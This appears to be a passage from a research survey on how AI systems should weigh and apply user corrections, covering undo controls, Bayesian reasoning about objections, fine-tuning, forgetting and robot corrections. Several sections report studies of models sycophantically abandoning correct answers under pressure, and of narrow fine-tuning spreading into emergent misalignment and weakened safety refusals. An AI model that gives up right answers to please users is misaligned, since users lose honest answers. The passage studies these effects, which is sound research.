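People sometimes regret a change that the system made exactly as they asked. Participants in the topic-model study used the undo button 58 times in about 3,000 changes. They used it most often after deleting a topic, reversing 10% of deletions, although deletion was one of the two operations that always worked perfectly. The researchers think these users were experimenting by deleting a topic to see how the rest of the model changed, then restoring it if they didn't like the result. If so, having deletions take effect at once was useful to them because they could undo them.

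Programmers also need to reverse changes they never requested. *Wink* (2026) reviewed coding-agent runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" and lists unrequested changes as a common fault, along with failure to follow instructions. An unexpected edit can break a program, unlike an unexpected word in a list of topics, which may be interesting. Tang and colleagues found that developers were more likely to take over when an agent did more than they had asked than with any other kind of problem. The researchers suggest that pressing undo is easier than explaining to the agent what to put back.

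*Digging into user control* recommends letting users lock the parts of a model they are happy with and easily reverse bad updates. It also suggests that when a system can't follow a request, it should either explain why or follow it only on the surface, for instance by displaying a word where the user put it without changing the underlying model. The second option would satisfy the wish for a quick, visible effect, but it could mislead people about what the model had learned. Earlier research cited in the paper found that controls that do nothing can still make people more satisfied if people can't easily check whether they work.

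Users demonstrably want a fast response, a visible effect on their own work and a way to undo it. A writing assistant can provide all three without changing the shared model. It can shorten the draft within seconds of the first "too long", keep the earlier version and let the user restore it. Participants in these experiments were not asked whether their corrections should also change the model for everyone else.

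## How often users' corrections are right

A lasting change can do more harm than a mistaken change to one draft, which the user can undo, so it matters how often corrections are right. Some users mislead a system on purpose, like the hostile user Hillel and colleagues simulated, but well-meant corrections can also go wrong in three ways. The user may be mistaken. The user may be right about the case on the screen, but the change may make other cases worse. Or the message may contain nothing for a model to learn.

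### How far an objection should lower confidence

Suppose a language model is 90% sure of its answer to a factual question, and the user replies that the answer is wrong. Suppose also that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right after the objection is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The answer is still more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the model should check it and change it only if the check finds a mistake. Reversing the answer at once would be over-updating within a single conversation. An objection from a second, independent user would lower the probability that the answer is right to 36%, but the same user repeating "no, that's wrong" would lower it much less.

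Real users may be less discerning than the ones in this example. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studied 1,777 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Language models judged whether the assistant was right and whether the user's next message pushed back. Pushback depended more on whether the assistant had disagreed with the user than on whether it was correct. Users pushed back against 24% of incorrect challenges and 19% of correct ones, and against 12% of incorrect endorsements and 7% of correct ones.

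Given the rates for challenges, an objection should lower a model's confidence only from 90% to about 88%. This estimate is rough, since a different model that judged a sample of the challenges produced rates of 27% and 14%, which would lower the confidence to 82%. These users were also defending their own positions, and people may be more reliable when they point out a wrong date or a program that doesn't run.

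Developers who use simulated users to measure how often corrections are right can get misleading results. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played the user in the same conversations, it pushed back against 49% of the incorrect challenges and 21% of the correct ones. It sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to be defending. A developer who relied on those rates would give real users' objections too much weight.

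### Right answers that models give up

Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with its user. In 2023, Laban and colleagues measured one form of it by asking ten models "are you sure?" after they answered. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the models changed 46% of their answers on average.

A model can improve its answer by changing it when a user objects. *PARROT* (2025) describes SycEval, a 2025 test in which models gave way to users' rebuttals on about 58% of mathematical and medical questions, mostly changing wrong answers to right ones. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's challenge may contain valid evidence, which makes changing the answer rational.

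In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of change separately. They gave four small open-weight models questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and mathematics. If a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer.

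| Model | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models that gave up right answers most readily also accepted evidence most readily. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure about claims it was asked to verify, the share of right answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but its acceptance of valid evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and acceptance of valid evidence reduced this trade-off but did not remove it in every case. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both giving up right answers and accepting evidence.

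Larger commercial models also give way, but how much depends on what the user says. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral scenarios, such as whether someone had acted wrongly. After the model gave its verdict, the user either stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without offering another. The researchers also asked each model again with no objection, and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. These are the results for four of the models:

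| Model | Extra changes after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after a mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted mild disputes better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gave way to opposing opinions far more often. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts in either case. Models changed their verdicts most on scenarios where their answers already varied between attempts, as they should if they were less sure. But some also abandoned verdicts that had never varied. In all 21 attempts, Sonnet 5 found it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it called this wrong after one sentence of disagreement.

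Moral verdicts have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by working through the problem again. It showed its working in 15% of replies when the user didn't object and in 70–91% after most of the polite objections. At least 84% of those reworked replies were correct. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working, and after an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

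The Bayes example requires the kind of checking that Sonnet 4.6 did, and a model needs room to reason before it replies to do that. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge containing no information can prompt a model to correct itself if the model can reason before answering. *Not One Belief* (2026) found instead that such challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Huang and Zhang ran nine of their eleven models with little or no reasoning before the reply, so their results may overstate how often the same models give way when they can reason first.

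### Valid corrections that models resist

A model can make the opposite mistake and keep a wrong answer after a good correction. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong attempt, another model with access to the right answer explained the error without revealing that answer. The paper also estimated how accurate each model would be if it used all the valid feedback.

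No model reached the target accuracy. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. The best models stayed 15–25% below the target on competition mathematics and 3–8% below it on graduate-level science. Most of the remaining errors came from models failing to apply clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options already identified as wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations, including overconfidence, but none accounted for the models' failure to apply feedback.

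The strongest model in that experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later results are better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good replies and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors with no feedback and 96% when the feedback explained how to fix them. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied how much the feedback revealed:

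| Feedback | Errors that Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 60% |
| What is wrong | 66% |
| How to fix it | 81% |

Even a bare complaint helped, but specific feedback helped about three times as much.

Models may also give a correction less weight because it comes from a user. When Ma and colleagues presented their reference notes as the user's own claims, the models accepted them 7–15 percentage points less often. Giving users' claims somewhat less weight is reasonable, since people misremember things, but the notes were just as informative as before.

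It is hard to tell from a conversation whether a model has accepted a valid correction or merely given in. In logs published in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gives the mean of some scores as 11, and a student asks, "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT apologises and changes its answer. The student was right, but ChatGPT could have written the same apology if the student had been wrong.

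### Edits that make sense one at a time

A user can be right about one case and still make the model worse. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied this with programs that use words and short phrases to classify film reviews as positive or negative. People decided which of these features to keep.

The researchers first studied how people make these decisions. They showed 100 online workers 56 words, one at a time, with examples from reviews and two invented scores, presented as estimates of how well a classifier would do with and without the word. Removing "amazing", for example, seemed to improve the classifier greatly. Both the emotional strength of a word and its scores influenced the workers, but emotional strength had about three times as much influence.

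In the next experiment, 25 students and researchers who knew some machine learning edited real classifiers. Each classifier had learned from 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and phrases. The participant judged whether 56 of the most informative ones were relevant. For each, the program trained the classifier with and without it and showed how both versions scored on another 100 reviews. If the participant called it irrelevant, the program removed it before showing the next one.

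Participants removed 28 words on average. The classifiers' average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews. On 2,500 reviews not used in the editing, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but the improvement that participants had seen on their screens did not appear on these reviews.

The 100 reviews were too few to guide 56 decisions. The two versions typically differed in F1 by 0.04 or 0.05, which a handful of reviews could account for. Someone who repeatedly picks the higher-scoring version fits the classifier to the peculiarities of those reviews, which is called overfitting. Relying on the meanings of words avoids this, but a word's meaning doesn't always show how useful it is to the classifier. The researchers' sentiment dictionary rates "Oscar" as neutral, although it can be strong praise in a film review.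 Each removal also changed the classifier that the participant edited next. Even when a classifier ended up better, its score had risen and fallen along the way, and the researchers couldn't identify what the successful participants had done differently.

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations to see whether other conditions would give better results. The simulated users chose edits by the meaning of words, by the score, or by a mixture of the two based on the real participants' decisions. Some deleted words, some replaced them with longer phrases such as "destroy the movie", and some worked through the most badly misclassified documents one by one. They edited three kinds of classifier for film reviews, tweets and spam, and stopped only after rejecting 1,000 changes in a row.

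No editing strategy or method of choosing edits produced a reliable average gain. Editing helped slightly with 500 examples, had no clear effect with 1,000, and did slight harm with 5,000. This agrees with the EluciDebug experiment, in which word adjustments were most useful when the program had few labelled messages. A person's knowledge of words can fill gaps in a small dataset, but a larger one already contains most of what the person could add.

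The experiments covered only one kind of correction, in which users could keep or remove words but not explain why, and the program obeyed every decision. Wu and colleagues suggest treating such edits as uncertain evidence and asking people instead to check the training data or look for patterns in the errors. The results also give developers a reason to test each change on cases they didn't use to choose it. For example, a developer who shortens emails after three complaints should look at emails that nobody complained about.

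### Messages with little to learn from

Many follow-up messages that look like corrections are not evidence of a mistake. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user's later messages in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. They counted praise as positive feedback, while negative feedback included complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. By this definition, 85 of the 86 WildChat messages from the fifth onwards were feedback, most of it negative.

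But their definition includes messages such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user may have wanted the label all along, or may have thought of it only after seeing the plot. A developer who treated every such message as a correction would conclude that the assistant almost always fails.

Automatic sorting was unreliable too. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused, so training on praise could teach a model to comply more often.

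Other messages apply only to the person who sent them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The original recipe wasn't wrong, and the next person may not want a vegan one. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A developer would also have to set aside messages that don't indicate what to do differently, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* does.

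To see how such noise affects training, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the replies that users had objected to. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the objection. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten replies. These are the scores for the WildChat data, where higher is better and the two tests use different scales:

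| Training | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Harder tasks: Vicuna | Harder tasks: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewritten without the objection | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten with the objection | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the objections improved results on short questions but worsened them on harder tasks, where Vicuna did worse than it had before training. The researchers suggest that the harder tasks come with clear instructions, and that models trained on objections may have learned to guess at unstated wishes instead of following those instructions closely.

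The scoring may also be at fault. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the replies, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models are poor at judging whether feedback has helped. For real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved only when it saw the feedback, the judge preferred the reply that resolved the complaint just 34% of the time. It often chose the other reply for its better style. This result shows that a developer could discard useful feedback because of a bad test. It doesn't show that Liu and colleagues' models were better than their scores suggest, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revising replies rather than training on them.

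### Where the user is the authority

All the evidence about mistaken users concerns questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. But the right length for an email does depend on the user, so if a user finds an email too long, it is too long for that user.

The same use of Bayes' rule can justify a large change. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a user is happy with the length of an email, and that users complain half the time when they dislike a length but only 1% of the time when they like it. One complaint lowers the assistant's confidence to 15%, so it should shorten the email without arguing. It still has to find out whether the user wants every email to be shorter.

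People also know a lot about their own files and working rules. Only Alice can say where Bob's hockey messages belong, and a lawyer knows how a client spells her name. Sometimes anyone can check a correction against records, for instance when a coding agent has broken an explicit instruction in the session.

This authority has limits. A new employee can misremember a company rule. A programmer knows that they want a faster program, but may propose a change that makes it slower. Someone who likes short emails has no special knowledge of what other people like.

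### Telling the cases apart

A system can first check whether a correction would hold for anyone who made the same request. The claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia is right or wrong for everybody, while a request for vegan pasta applies to one person. Language models can already sort most feedback this way. A human annotator who checked 165 of these decisions from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study judged 86% right and 7% wrong, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

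If a correction concerns a fact, the system can check whether it contains new information. "Are you sure?" contains none, but it is still a reason to repeat a calculation. A number, a quotation or an error message gives the system something specific to check. If the correction is about taste, the system can act on it at once for that user. When a message could be about either, asking a short question is safer than guessing. For example, "this figure looks wrong" could refer to a chart's data or its colours.

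Corrections are hardest to check when they depend on knowledge the model lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of replies, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose the right reply 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but only 72% of the time when it would have needed the feedback. A model that checks corrections against its own knowledge is therefore most likely to reject the ones it most needs. To check those, it needs outside help, such as a source, a calculator or a person who knows the subject.

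## What a handful of examples does to a model

The less a model has learned, the more each new example changes it, and the change may affect many cases the user never looked at.

### Fifty emails in five folders

In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) tested whether corrections to keywords help an email program that has had very little mail to learn from. They recruited 43 students with no background in computer science. Data corruption destroyed 13 students' logs, so the accuracy results come from the other 30.

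The messages came from employees of the energy company Enron. The program started with 50 of them, ten in each of five folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt, Enron News and Systems. Participants had 40 minutes to work through up to 50 more, and the researchers then tested the program on another 1,051. For each message, the program displayed the ten keywords behind its choice of folder. Participants could change the folder, add or delete keywords, and raise a keyword's weight, though they couldn't lower it. They averaged about 116 keyword changes each. After each correction, the program sorted the inbox again and highlighted in red every message it now assigned to a different folder.

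The program learned from the keywords by treating them as a second classifier. For each unsorted message, it scored every folder by adding up the weights of that folder's keywords found in the message. Suppose a user has given "creditors" a weight of 2 and "court" a weight of 1.5 in the Bankrupt folder, and "announcement" a weight of 1 in Enron News. A message with all three words scores 3.5 for Bankrupt and 1 for Enron News, a lead of 2.5. The program took the ten messages with the largest leads, labelled them with the winning folders, and added them to the training set of its main classifier. The researchers also tried this approach on suggestions that students had written on printed emails.

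This lets a few keywords have a large effect, but it also multiplies mistakes. One badly chosen keyword could add ten wrong messages to a folder that started with ten.

The researchers trained three versions of the classifier for each participant. The baseline learned from the messages the participant had handled, but with the folders chosen by the messages' original owners. The second version used the participant's own folder choices, and the third used those choices and the participant's keywords. The third version beat the baseline for 60% of participants. It also beat the second version for 60%, though not for the same people.

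The changes were often huge. Compared with the baseline, keywords raised one person's accuracy by 54 percentage points and lowered another's by 46. They mostly cancelled out, as the averages of the individual scores show:

| What the classifier learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Owners' folders (baseline) | 28.8% |
| Participants' folders | 28.2% |
| Participants' folders and keywords | 30.1% |

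For ten of the 30 people, the version with keywords sorted no more than 12% of the test emails correctly.

Participants agreed with the original owners' filing only 64% of the time on average. They were sorting Enron employees' mail and couldn't know why an owner had put a message in one folder rather than another. Stumpf and colleagues think people might make fewer errors with their own email. But bad filing doesn't explain the most extreme results. The person whose classifier gained 54 points had agreed with the owners on 56% of messages, while the one whose classifier lost 46 points had agreed on 92%.

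### Why one email could move a whole folder

To examine the swings more closely, the researchers took one participant's baseline classifier and added training emails one at a time. Every email had its owner's label, so user error played no part. Accuracy swung wildly until the classifier had been trained on about 70 emails, then began to improve steadily. The first 50 emails were added folder by folder, which explains some of the early jumps, but the later ones were in random order. The most dramatic drop came with the 51st email, when the classifier went from sorting many of the Systems messages correctly to getting almost none of them right. All the participants' classifiers went through a similar unstable period.

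Stumpf and colleagues attribute the swings to a lack of training data, which let each new example shift the boundaries between folders. Like EluciDebug, the program used naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message. To see how much one email can change, suppose hundreds of automatic messages all contain the same five words. None of these words has occurred in the Personal folder, so each has only its one imaginary occurrence there, and the classifier favours Systems over Personal by 20 to 1.

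Now someone files one email containing those five words under Personal. Each word's count in that folder goes from 1 to 2, which roughly doubles its probability. Together, the five doublings multiply the odds of Personal by 32, so the classifier now favours Personal by 1.6 to 1. The same shift applies to every message with those five words, so hundreds of them change folders at once. If each word had already counted 100 times in Personal, one more email would have raised the odds by only about 5%.

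Naive Bayes makes this worse by treating the words as independent. The five words always occur together, so they are one piece of evidence, but the classifier counts them as five.

Participants saw the result as a large block of red in the inbox. One wrote that "a small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder". In comments after the session, 28% of the 43 participants said the system learned too much, and 37% said it learned too little. Both can be true of the same classifier, because one keyword can move a large group of similar messages when two folders are nearly tied for them, while ten keywords may move nothing when one folder is far ahead. Limiting the size of each step would have reduced the first problem but made the second worse.

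Participants undid only 1.3% of their keyword changes. They were most likely to do so when a change had moved many messages into the wrong folders. Seven also asked for ways to make the system unlearn something.

### Starting with more knowledge

Classifiers today usually start from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, so they have less to learn from the user. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated a person labelling Amazon reviews ten at a time. One task was to recognise reviews of books. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each review into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers.

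Over 100 runs, each with 200 randomly chosen labelled reviews, the classifier's median F1 was 0.83. The best score with 10,000 labelled reviews was 0.93. When the program selected the reviews with its least certain predictions for the person to label, 200 were enough to reach 0.91. But with fewer than about 20 labels, just counting words may work better than using a pretrained model.

Levonian and colleagues also found that a program's accuracy is hard to estimate from so few examples. Estimates varied widely when the user labelled a random sample of reviews. When the program instead selected the reviews with its least certain predictions, the estimate was too low and fell as the user labelled more.

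### Learning from the user's reply

A large language model starts out knowing much more than a classifier with 50 emails, so a few corrections might change it in the right way without disrupting the rest of its behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), their method of re-scoring a model's reply in light of what the user writes next. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In SDPO, the model learns to imitate how it would behave itself if it had already seen the user's reaction.

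To do the re-scoring, the program gives the model the original request again, adds the user's reply, and tells the model to treat it as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program goes through the old one instead, and training then makes each token, or word piece, more or less likely according to its score:

score = ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

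In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES" but continues into a full sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 before the objection to 0.9 after it. Its score is then 0.12, so training barely affects it. If the probability of the comma that follows falls from 0.6 to 0.03, its score is −3.0, and training strongly discourages continuing after "YES". Because this method scores each token separately, it can get more out of a single objection than a thumbs-down, which would count against the entire reply, including the part that was right.

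Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which had to summarise posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. They measured its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its summary to one from the untrained model. The win rate rose from 50% to over 85% after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200.

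In the longer experiment, the larger Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, without losing the earlier ones. The user profiles for this kind of test included a dislike of emojis, a dislike of filler such as "Good question", and a wish for short answers with little formatting. One reply can satisfy all of these preferences.

### How fifty interactions compare with three complaints

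All the users in these personalisation experiments were language models. In the summarising test, Qwen3-8B both wrote the user's replies and judged the results, so the trained model may have learned partly to score well with that particular judge. In the experiment with three preferences, Claude Haiku 4.5 did both jobs because smaller models were too unreliable. The researchers told the simulated users to comment briefly, and only on whether the answer suited their preferences. Real users often say nothing, change the subject or complain about something else.

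Fifty interactions is also much more than a handful. Someone who complains about long emails three times a week would take about four months to make 50 complaints. The program updated the model's weights only once every 16 interactions, so three complaints would not have triggered an update, and 50 interactions led to about three updates.

The 85% win rate measures how often the new summaries were better for this user, but not how much better they were. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the original model with the user's preferences written into its instructions. Training did as well as the written instructions and sometimes better, but the instructions required no interactions.

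*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight simulated users and three newer models, updating the weights after every interaction. In checks made between 50 and 250 interactions, win rates averaged 84.5% to 89%, depending on the model. But when the models could see only a short stretch of past conversation, one was unstable in the early interactions, and another did well at first and then declined. Doubling the length of that stretch did not prevent later declines.

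The model did better when it also kept a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and periodically revised the list by going back over several batches of evidence. Adding short summaries of the conversations raised average win rates to between 88% and 92%. Lists that the model updated one batch at a time were less reliable, because early errors persisted and recent remarks could overwrite preferences that were still valid.

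The fastest learning by weight changes so far is in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model behind a personal assistant. The users, also simulated, were a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. In every session the user opened with a request that didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the assistant's first reply to meet the preference three sessions in a row.

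They combined two signals. A separate model rated each reply from the user's reaction, and when the reaction contained a specific correction, it turned this into a hint for a method similar to SDPO. They also tested each signal alone, and compared the results with Mem0, a system that saves notes and leaves the weights unchanged:

| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing a model | Sessions needed, a separate model for each |
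|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Saved notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

For a single user, saved notes worked as quickly as training the weights. Training was clearly quicker only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the users' preferences were related, and the shared model also had three people's sessions to learn from. A teacher who wants warm comments doesn't conflict with a student who dislikes bold text, so the test provides little evidence about users who want opposite things.

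The experiment also shows why such methods need a limit on how much any one token can count. A hint changed the probabilities of some tokens so drastically that Wang and colleagues had to add one. In a separate test on problems that required tools, a model trained without the limit wrote longer and longer answers until half of them ran out of space, compared with a fifth when the limit was used.

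### What a model forgets

Training a model on new material can make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* linked this forgetting to how much training changes the model's output. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by anywhere from about 2% to about 10%.

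The training method makes a large difference even when the conversations are the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, with about 50,000 user replies. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on tests of following instructions, mathematics and coding, creative writing, and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B followed instructions better but did slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's replies in those conversations, its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 for following instructions and from 58.1 to 51.2 for knowledge. Some of those replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so imitation taught the model replies that people had objected to.

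*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that fine-tuning did most of its damage to coding, mathematics, following instructions and handling harmful requests. Scores fell less on tests that don't require the model to write an answer, so a developer who checks an update only with multiple-choice questions could miss the problem. The paper also found that well-chosen settings, above all a learning rate that isn't too high, gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.

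The first few updates may be the riskiest. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) links the forgetting in each step to how badly the current model fits the new data. With a constant learning rate, the potential damage is usually greatest at the start, when the fit is worst. If this also holds for very small amounts of data, systems that adapt after one or two corrections are at particular risk, because all their updates are early ones. Starting with small steps would reduce the risk but also weaken the response to the first correction.

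Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. A few well-chosen examples can counteract this. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) selected safety examples by how the model responded in them and how many kinds of harm they covered. Adding five of these for every 10,000 training examples (0.05%) reduced harmful output by up to 41%.

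### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also teach a model more than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of models cheating on tasks. The paper itself studies a milder case, closer to ordinary corrections, in which a developer deliberately trains a model to take one narrow stance and the model adopts a broad ideology as a side effect.

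*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model in smaller steps mostly weakens a lesson rather than narrowing it. The researchers trained five open-weight models on between 2,048 and 6,144 examples of unsafe advice about a single subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. After they converted the rates of unsafe advice to a standard statistical scale, the results for each pair of subjects lay close to a straight line. For example, the rate of unsafe medical answers accounted for 97% of the variation in the rate of unsafe answers about do-it-yourself repairs. Gentler training produced less unsafe advice about repairs mainly because it also produced less about medicine.

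If a correction about emails also changes how the model writes reports, a lower learning rate will weaken both effects, and the user will have to complain about the emails again. This is a problem for the idea that damping makes corrections safe. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that harmful behaviour usually spread further as models learned their narrow training data better.

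Changing only part of the model did help. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues updated just three of them. Updating the last three instead of the first three reduced the slope of the line between medicine and repairs from 0.63 to 0.37. If training raised the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%, and the rate for repairs started at 16%, the rate for repairs would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one.

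But the same approach did not stop sycophancy from spreading. Models that learned to flatter users about the law flattered them almost as much about finance and sport, whichever layers the researchers updated. Hwang and colleagues warn that a personalised model may mistake feedback on its style for a request to agree with the user. If this habit also spreads to every subject, a user who praises the assistant for agreeing about an email could get less honest answers about money.

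The content and format of the training examples matter, as well as their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples from a training set lowered the model's rate of harmful behaviour by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing only the format, for instance from ordinary chat to a request for advice, could greatly change how far the behaviour spread.

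Nearly all of this evidence comes from thousands of examples that push in one direction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used sets of 4,500. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts only sets of at least 4,000, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. Three complaints about long emails are less than a thousandth of that, and none of these experiments indicates that three examples could change a model's character. But a company that trains its shared model on everyone's complaints about length could easily collect 4,000 that all push in one direction.

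Some evidence exists on the effect of a few dozen examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on harmful financial advice until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, then switched to safe advice on the same topics. After just 40 safe examples, the harmful answers had almost disappeared, and another round of harmful training did not bring them back. But the safe examples were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model harmful again by retraining it on harmful advice.

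## How widely one correction should apply

A few complaints can make an assistant shorten the wrong things, even if they can't change a model's character. Suppose a user wants emails half as long but is happy with the length of reports. One assistant cuts this user's emails from 300 words to 150 and changes nothing else. A more cautious assistant makes a much smaller change, cutting everything by 10%, but does worse on both emails and reports. Its emails are still too long at 270 words, and a 2,000-word report that was fine loses 200 words.

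How widely a correction should apply is a separate question from how much it should change the model. Smaller updates weaken the wanted and unwanted effects together. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues found that gentler training weakened a lesson without narrowing it. To apply a correction to the right cases, a system has to work out which property the user objected to and when the objection holds. The comment "too long" at least names the property, but a push on a robot's arm doesn't, so robotics researchers have had to work on the problem with even less information.

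### One push, several possible meanings

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. If the arm holds the cup too high, the person sitting next to it pushes the arm down. Under the most common control method, a robot gives way during the push and then returns to its original path. Losey and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence of how the person wanted the robot to do the rest of the task.

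Their robot scores each possible path on a few features, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is, and multiplies each feature by a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and assumes that the person intended the bent path. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the intended path − feature on the planned path)

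Here α sets the step size. The robot plans a new path with the new weights. Ten people tried this robot and another that returned to its old path. They used less force and spent less time correcting the robot that updated its weights, but they didn't find it more predictable.

A correction applies more widely when a robot uses it to update its weights than when the robot only bends its path. In one simulation, a robot carried coffee over a laptop. When it only bent its path, each push fixed a short stretch, but when it updated its weights, it learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and needed no more help. A robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next one.

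With the same formula, the robot can also learn things the person never meant to teach. Pushing the arm down may tilt the cup, in which case the robot also changes the weight for the cup's angle, and the person has to push again to undo this. A method that the group first published in 2018 assumes that each push concerns only one feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push changes the table feature by 0.4 and the angle feature by 0.1, and α is 1, updating both weights changes them by 0.4 and 0.1. The 2018 method still changes the table weight by 0.4 but leaves the angle weight unchanged.

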